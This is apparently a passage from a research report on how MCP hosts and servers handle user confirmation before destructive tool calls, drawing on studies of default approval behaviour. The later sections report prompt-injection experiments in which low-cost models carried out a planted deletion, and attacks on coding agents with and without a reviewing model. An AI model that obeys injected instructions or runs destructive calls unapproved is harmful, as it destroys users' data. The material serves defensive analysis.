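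A server can weaken the host's formal duties by supporting only an old revision. Host developers can avoid this by applying the current display rules to every form. The older elicitation rules don't forbid a host from showing more than they require, and using one dialog for all servers is probably less work than building separate ones. According to the official Python SDK's documentation, questions in the old and new formats reach the same code in the host.

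A modern host and a legacy server are incompatible, but the host can't rely on the server to reject its requests. The server may apply the old rules to a method that exists in both eras, such as `tools/call`, so a deletion could go through even though the two sides never agreed on a version. With local servers, hosts SHOULD send `server/discover` first. A legacy server doesn't recognize this request, so the host can detect the mismatch before it sends a tool call.

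Updating an SDK doesn't necessarily change the revision either, so users can't infer a host's duties from the age of its software. A client built with the beta of the new TypeScript SDK doesn't use 2026-07-28 by default, according to Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*. Developers can turn on an automatic mode, described in Model Context Protocol's *Protocol versions*, that tests each server and picks the protocol era when it connects.

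### How long deprecated features last

Before 2026, the maintainers had no fixed notice period for removing features. In revision 2025-03-26, they added a way to send several messages in one batch, then removed it in the next revision, less than three months later. Model Context Protocol's proposal for a deprecation policy cites this removal as an example of the problem.

The Model Context Protocol's *Feature Lifecycle and Deprecation Policy* normally requires a deprecated feature to stay in the specification for at least twelve months. The period starts when the maintainers release the revision that marks the feature as deprecated, not when they approve the proposal. They can shorten it to as little as ninety days for an active security risk, but only if there is a published security advisory or documented attacks, and the problem can't be fixed without removing the feature.

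Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026) lists the first revision released on or after 28 July 2027 as the earliest that could remove sampling, though the maintainers may keep it longer. Removal won't affect older revisions, so a host and server that agree on one can keep using sampling if their SDKs support it. In the Python SDK, the deprecated methods still work in sessions on revision 2025-11-25 or earlier but display a warning, according to Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features*.

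The deprecation policy covers required behaviour as well as messages and data types, so the maintainers would apparently have to give a year's notice before dropping the rule on tool confirmation. However, they removed the advice on rate limiting for elicitation without listing it as deprecated. They adopted the policy in the same revision, so it may not have applied to that change, or they may have considered the deletion editorial.

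The policy sets no notice period for making a rule stricter, so the maintainers could change the SHOULD for confirmation prompts to a MUST in the next revision, as they did for elicitation in November 2025.

### The next releases

In *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*, Delimarsky and Soria Parra (2026) announced on 11 November that the specification would be released twice a year, generally on the last Tuesday of March and September. The first release is due on 30 March 2027, replacing an earlier target of December 2026, and the next on 28 September 2027. The September release is therefore the earliest scheduled one that could remove sampling, fourteen months after its deprecation.

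For the March release, proposals must be final by about mid-January, and any that miss that deadline move to a later release. SDK developers then have until mid-February to publish test versions. In the last month, the maintainers will accept only critical security fixes and fixes for defects that would block the release.

Judging by their titles, none of the final or accepted proposals in the Model Context Protocol's index would change when a host asks the user about a tool call. The proposed annotations, which aren't in that index, would give hosts more information for deciding when to ask but would not change their duty to ask.

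Tool confirmation isn't among the roadmap's five priority areas either. API Evangelist's *The MCP Roadmap Is An API Roadmap* (2026) lists them as messaging between agents, HTTP connections, agent identity and enterprise security, improvements to the protocol's basic features, and easier SDKs. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra, 2026) mentions server-initiated events as part of this work. Such events could let a server notify a host that something has happened, but under the current rules a question to the user must still follow a request from the host.

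## What deployed servers and hosts do

The rules on confirmation leave so much to developers that a user's protection depends on what developers chose. For their November 2026 study, Yao and colleagues read the source code of MCP servers and hosts, recorded what each does before a destructive action, and then paired the servers with the hosts. In most pairings, neither the server nor the host prompts the user for confirmation.

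The results describe how the software behaves with its default settings. Some operators turn confirmation on and some users turn it off, so the results don't measure how often people lose data.

### How many servers ask

The official registry listed 29,242 GitHub repositories, of which 17,554 were public, original, unarchived projects in Python, TypeScript or JavaScript. Yao and colleagues selected the 200 of these with the most stars and 800 others at random. A program searched the code for tools and flagged 1,995 of the 16,711 it found as possibly destructive, for instance because the name contained a verb such as "delete" or "send". The researchers sampled 366 of the flagged tools. Two AI models independently classified each one, with a third settling disagreements, and labeled 269 as destructive.

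They sorted the destructive tools into five tiers according to what the server does by default:

| Tier | What the server does | Estimated share of destructive tools |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Nothing | 70% |
| T1 | Marks the tool as destructive but never asks | 20% |
| T2 | Accepts a flag or code from the model if no person answers | 8.9% |
| T3 | Asks the user, but proceeds if the host can't relay the question | 0.2% |
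| T4 | Refuses unless a person has answered | 0.5% |

When they can't get a human answer, T3 tools proceed (fail open) and T4 tools refuse (fail closed). A T4 tool can request confirmation through elicitation or a channel outside MCP, such as its own approval page.

The study's main result for servers is that an estimated 90% of destructive tools (T0 and T1 combined) have no server-side confirmation, with a 95% interval of 82% to 95%. The split between T0 and T1 is far less certain, since the interval for T0 alone runs from 43% to 88%. The sampled T3 tools came from only three repositories and the T4 tools from only five, too few to calculate an interval for either.

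The 90% figure includes an estimate for tools the search program missed. When the two AI models listed every tool in 40 of the repositories, they found 319 destructive ones, of which the program had flagged only 54. Developers had often registered the others in ways the program didn't recognise. None of the missed tools was T3 or T4, so adding them raised the share without confirmation. Among flagged tools alone, that share is about 75% under the simpler of the study's two weightings. The 90% figure therefore depends heavily on the 40 repositories, though leaving out any one of them keeps it between 87% and 91%.

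The AI models' tier labels seem reliable. Two people labelled 60 of the tools without seeing the models' answers and agreed with the models on the tier for 58. The researchers also edited the confirmation code of 20 tools to put them in a known tier and wrote 30 artificial servers, and both models placed all of them correctly. The models had more trouble judging whether a tool was destructive, and sometimes labelled as destructive actions that people considered reversible.

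### What servers do when they cannot ask

Only 36 of the 1,000 repositories mention elicitation. Yao and colleagues read all of them and found 168 tools, in 19 repositories, that by default ask the user before a destructive action. They then checked what each tool does if the host can't relay the question:

| What the tool does | Tools |
|---|---|
| Falls back to a flag the model can set | 100 |
| Proceeds | 30 |
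| Refuses | 38 |

So 130 of the 168 tools can still run without a human answer. The 100 with a flag give the user little more protection than the 30 that simply proceed, because the model can set the flag without asking anyone. These counts cover only the sample and are not estimates for the whole registry, and a server with dozens of tools weighs heavily in them. Counted by repository, 13 of the 19 have at least one tool that can run without a human answer.

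Some developers leave confirmation to the host on purpose. One release of the MCP plugin for QGIS, an open-source mapping program, turned the server's own confirmation off by default so that destructive tools "no longer prompt twice", according to the changelog in the QGIS plugin directory (2026). Yao and colleagues quote the reason given in the project's instructions for developers: "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". The double prompt was a nuisance that a user had reported. But most of the hosts in the study do not gate these calls, so someone who connects the plugin to one of them now gets no prompt.

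Couchbase's *Elicitation / Confirmation for Tool Calls* (2026) documents a similar choice for the company's database server. By default, no tool requires confirmation. An operator can list tools that do, but a listed tool still runs without confirmation if the host doesn't support elicitation. Because the list applies to tools rather than actions, listing `delete_document_by_id` doesn't require confirmation when the model deletes the same document through the general query tool.

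A server can treat some actions more strictly than others. Harness's *Approvals and safety* describes a software delivery server that asks for confirmation before it creates, updates, executes or deletes anything. Without elicitation, it blocks deletions and lets the other three proceed. This fits the idea that a server should refuse only what the user can't undo, except that the effects of executing something may be as hard to reverse as a deletion. The page's introduction also says that the server stops when it can't get confirmation, which is true only of deletions, so an operator who reads only the introduction would expect more protection than the server gives.

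### How many hosts ask

To study hosts, Yao and colleagues chose 41 open-source hosts and SDKs, favouring those with the most GitHub stars. An AI coding agent traced what happens to an ordinary MCP tool call in a fresh installation of each host, or in the simplest documented use of each SDK. A second agent, from another company, independently traced 20 of the 41 and reached the same result each time.

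Of the 41, 32 have no approval step by default, seven prompt the user, one decides from annotations and one asks a model to classify the call. The study's full list shows that the type of software makes a large difference:

| Default for an ordinary tool call | Command-line and editor tools | Other applications | SDKs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts the user | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Decides from annotations | 1 | 0 | 0 |
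| Uses a model as classifier | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has no approval step | 3 | 13 | 16 |

The seven applications that prompt the user are Crush, Gemini CLI, Kimi Code CLI, Continue, Visual Studio Code, Zed and the chat program Jan. The others are mainly chat programs and workflow platforms, such as LibreChat, Open WebUI and n8n. One possible explanation for why so few chat programs prompt is that they seemed harmless until they could connect to outside tools, while developers of coding tools may have built approval in early because their agents run shell commands.

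A host with no approval step by default may still offer one. The study places goose, an AI agent, in this group, but goose's documentation describes a mode in which the user approves every tool and another that requires approval only for riskier actions. The default is the autonomous mode. Three other hosts have checks too narrow to catch an ordinary deletion. LobeHub, for example, prompts only for certain shell commands and for files that contain credentials.

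Developers use SDKs to build applications, so a finished application may ask the user for approval even if its SDK doesn't do so by default. Of the 16 SDKs, seven have an approval option that is off by default, five others let the developer insert a check before each call, and four provide neither. But a developer who follows the shortest example in the documentation ships an application that never asks for approval.

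Of the 32 hosts without an approval step, only six compensate by showing the server's elicitation requests to the user by default. Another six can show them if the developer supplies the code, and 19 can't show them at all. The remaining host, Microsoft's AutoGen, rejects the requests unless the developer has written a handler.

In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) confirmed permission controls for MCP in 29 of 40 coding agents, and the controls were active by default in 22 of those 29. These results are more reassuring, but they are compatible with the table, partly because coding tools do better there too. The paper also counts controls that restrict which servers or tools an agent may use, and these can be active without anyone being asked about a particular deletion.

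### Test runs

Because reading source code can mislead, Yao and colleagues also ran seven of the hosts with their small notes server and asked each to delete a note. When the server only marked the tool as destructive, the coding agent opencode and four SDKs deleted the note without a prompt. Crush showed a dialog before the call reached the server. One result differed from the source reading, because the code in opencode's repository supports elicitation but the version people could install at the time did not.

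The same four SDKs hosted the prompt injection runs, in which four of five low-cost models carried out the planted deletion in 479 of 960 runs. Each SDK hosted 240 runs, with between 105 and 126 deletions. Results varied less between SDKs than between models because none of the SDKs had a step that could stop the call, so the outcome depended almost entirely on whether the model attempted it. A company that relies on its model to resist injections is therefore exposed whenever it switches to a cheaper one.

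### Pairing tools with hosts

Neither set of results shows how often a destructive call would run unapproved, because a prompt on either side is enough. Yao and colleagues therefore paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each of the 41 hosts and worked out what would happen by default:

1. If the host prompts for that tool, a person decides.
2. If it doesn't, and the tool has its own approval channel outside MCP, the server asks there.
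3. If the tool uses elicitation and the host shows such requests, the user gets the server's question.
4. If the host doesn't show them, a T4 tool refuses.
5. In every other case the call runs with no enforced approval.

Pairs with Qwen Code, the host that uses a classifier, form a separate category unless the server asks for confirmation or refuses the call. Each tool is weighted by the number of registry tools it represents, and all hosts are weighted equally.

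Among pairs with the 25 applications, 60.7% have no enforced approval. The host prompts the user in 31.9%, the server requests confirmation in 2.9%, and the server refuses in 0.4%. Including the SDKs raises the share without enforced approval to 74.9%. The 60.7% figure is more useful for someone choosing a finished application, because the 74.9% figure assumes that developers add no approval checks when they build on an SDK.

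These percentages mostly reflect the choice of hosts. Sixteen of the 25 applications (64%) have no approval step, and servers request confirmation so rarely that the unapproved share can't fall far below that. When the researchers added seven closed-source products, including Claude Desktop and Cursor, the share for applications fell to 47.5%, almost exactly what one would expect if none of the seven left any pair unapproved. However, they classified these products from documentation instead of code. The percentages also don't account for use, because an application with a million users counts the same as one with a thousand.

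Pairs outside the unapproved group do not always involve a human decision either. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode, in which a classifier rather than the user reviews actions, would become the default in most Claude apps on three of its plans. A change like this by one company can quickly make figures for defaults out of date.

### One tool in four hosts

One server in the registry has a tool that drops an entire database. The tool asks the user to confirm through elicitation, but proceeds without confirmation if the host doesn't support elicitation. Cline, LibreChat, the OpenAI Agents SDK and Semantic Kernel leave the tool unguarded by default, according to Yao and colleagues, who don't name the server.

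Suppose a user asks LibreChat to remove last month's test database, and the model picks the production database by mistake. LibreChat has no approval step, so it forwards the call to the server. The server is written to ask "Drop this database?" first, but LibreChat hasn't declared support for elicitation, so the server skips the question and drops the database. The user learns of it from the model's reply. The developer's confirmation would have worked in a test with a host that supports elicitation.

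The same tool behaves differently in other hosts. The last column shows what would happen if its developer changed it to fail closed.

| Host | Does the host prompt? | Does it relay the server's question? | Tool as written (fails open) | If the tool failed closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibreChat | No | No | Runs without asking | Refuses |
| Goose | No | Yes | Server asks | Server asks |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | No | Host asks | Host asks, then the server refuses |
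| Visual Studio Code | Yes | Yes | Both ask | Both ask |

Failing closed protects the LibreChat user, who then has to drop the test database some other way. In Gemini CLI, failing closed is worse than failing open, because the user reads the prompt and approves the call, but the server still refuses it. Both hosts send the server the same information, so the developer can't write one rule that suits both.

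### What would close the gap

Yao and colleagues calculated how the results would change if everyone adopted one of three defaults. These are their figures for the 25 applications:

| Default | Destructive tools: unapproved | Destructive tools: refused | Other flagged tools: user asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| As observed | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host relays elicitation | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
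| Every host prompts unless a tool is annotated safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool fails closed | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Supporting elicitation in every host would achieve little by itself because so few tools use it. When a server deletes a note without asking, the host has no question to relay to the user.

Failing closed would prevent destructive calls from running unapproved, but 71.0% of them would be refused because most applications can't show the confirmation request. Developers of popular servers would surely get complaints, and many would switch the check off again. Making both changes would in principle solve both problems, since every destructive tool would request confirmation and every host would pass the request to the user. But that requires work from the developers of thousands of servers, whereas changing a host's default protects its users whichever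 servers they connect.

The most practical remedy therefore seems to be for the host to prompt unless a tool is annotated read-only or non-destructive. This follows the specification's default, which treats a tool without annotations as destructive. The remaining 5.4% are destructive tools whose servers mark them as safe and don't ask the user for confirmation. If the host skipped the prompt only for tools marked read-only, it would also catch those wrongly marked non-destructive, but it would prompt more often.

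That 5.4% is probably too low because it covers only tools the search program flagged. With the missed tools included, the share across all 41 hosts is at least 10.6%. The figure also depends on servers annotating their tools honestly. A host that applied the rule to every server a user installs would remove prompts based on annotations from servers the user should not trust.

### The price in prompts

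The drawback of this remedy is that the user has to answer a question about a non-destructive tool in 82.6% of pairs, up from 32.5% (last column). That column covers only tools that the search program had flagged as possibly destructive and that turned out not to be, so it doesn't show the share of all harmless calls that would trigger a prompt. It mostly leaves out ordinary search tools, many of which would also trigger prompts, since more than half of the tools on typical local servers have no annotations. The pairs also don't reflect how often the model calls each tool, although one unannotated search tool that an agent calls a hundred times a day would interrupt the user more than fifty tools it never calls.

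More prompts also make each one less effective. If LibreChat started prompting and its users were as attentive as the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment, they might stop between one in twenty and one in six harmful calls, compared with none today. That improvement would be much smaller than a fall from 60.7% to 5.4% suggests. Yao and colleagues note that they count whether a human decision exists, not whether the person reads the prompt.

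A classifier might avoid the trade-off between coverage and the number of prompts. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode included a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested. The comparison is suggestive at best, because users chose their own mode and may have given the two modes different work, and another model graded the harm.

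Zhu and colleagues provide better-controlled evidence that some form of review matters. They gave six coding agents tasks containing planted attacks and compared automatic approval with a setting in which a separate model, rather than the user, reviewed each permission request. Attacks succeeded in 95.6% of checks under automatic approval and 29.2% under review. Review also interfered with legitimate work, and the agents met 77.1% of task requirements with it, compared with 95.4% without it.

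### Why another study found approval in 37.2% of applications

*An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) covers 1,723 open-source applications that connect to MCP servers and have at least ten stars on GitHub. For each application, a language model read up to 20 relevant files and judged whether the code contained a step that holds a tool call until the user allows or denies it. It found such a step in 638 of the 1,714 applications it could classify (37.2%).

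The remaining 62.8% is a share of the applications that Majeed and colleagues counted, while the 60.7% that Yao and colleagues report is a share of pairs of an application and a destructive tool. The closeness of the two figures is therefore largely a coincidence. Yao and colleagues' more comparable figure is that eight of their 25 applications, or 32%, have an approval step based on fixed rules by default.

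Even those two percentages measure different things. Majeed and colleagues checked whether the code contains an approval step, so a prompt that users have to switch on could count. Yao and colleagues followed the path a call takes in a fresh installation, where such a prompt does not count. For the desktop assistant 5ire, for example, Majeed and colleagues describe a prompt before each tool call, with the choices always, never and once, whereas Yao and colleagues record no approval step. The prompt may be off by default, or the two teams may have read different versions of the code.

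The 37.2% figure can include applications where the prompt is optional, so it is best read as a rough upper limit on how many of these applications ask for approval by default. The true share could be higher, because the model was told to answer yes only when the files clearly showed an approval step, and it may have missed some. Still, in a check of 30 applications, 96.5% of the model's labels were correct across all the features in the study.

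The samples also differ. Yao and colleagues selected popular hosts, while Majeed and colleagues included small projects and many programs that aren't assistants. About 22% of the applications in the Majeed sample are tools for building or testing AI systems, and about 10% are infrastructure that manages other MCP servers. An approval dialog makes little sense in some of these because there may be no user to answer it.

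Of the applications Majeed and colleagues could classify, 77.2% let the user enable or disable servers or tools in advance, and 90.8% keep a log. The most common arrangement, found in 40.0% of applications, has both of these controls but no approval step. Users of these applications can disable `delete_note` entirely but can't allow one deletion and refuse the next. Another 20.0% have neither enable/disable controls nor an approval step, so the model can run any tool the servers offer.

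### A way for hosts to declare approval

The refusal in Gemini CLI and the double prompt in QGIS have the same cause, which is that the server can't tell whether the host has asked. Yao and colleagues propose a new capability by which a host would declare that it obtains human approval. They don't specify a format, but under the current revision it could travel with the other capabilities on every request. In this sketch, the name `humanApproval` is invented:

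```json
"io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {
  "humanApproval": {}
}
```

A server that received this declaration with a `delete_note` call could proceed without asking again. If the declaration was missing, the server could ask through elicitation, or refuse if the host didn't support elicitation. Servers could then fail closed without blocking or re-prompting people who had already approved the call.

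By the study's figures, 79.4% of pairs across all 41 hosts would end in a refusal if every destructive tool failed closed. In 14.4% of all pairs, the server would refuse a call that the user had already approved in the host's own prompt. The new capability would let those calls through, but about 65% of pairs would still end in a refusal, because most hosts neither prompt nor relay questions and so could not truthfully declare the capability. It would make failing closed fairer, but refusals would remain common until more hosts ask users for confirmation.

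Servers could not verify the declaration, just as they cannot verify the client's name, which they should not rely on for security. A host could declare approval it never obtains, perhaps just to stop servers from refusing its calls. But a server that trusts elicitation responses already depends on the host in the same way, since a host can return "accept" without showing anyone the form. The new capability would require no additional trust from such a server.

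A harder problem is that a host's declaration that it obtains approval may not hold for every call. If a Zed user has chosen "always" for `delete_note`, Zed no longer prompts them, but it could still declare that it obtains approval. The server would then skip its own prompt, and the note would be deleted without anyone approving that particular deletion. Hosts could fix this by reporting approval for each call and stating whether the user approved those exact inputs or gave a standing permission. The server could then accept a standing permission for adding a note but require new approval before deleting one.
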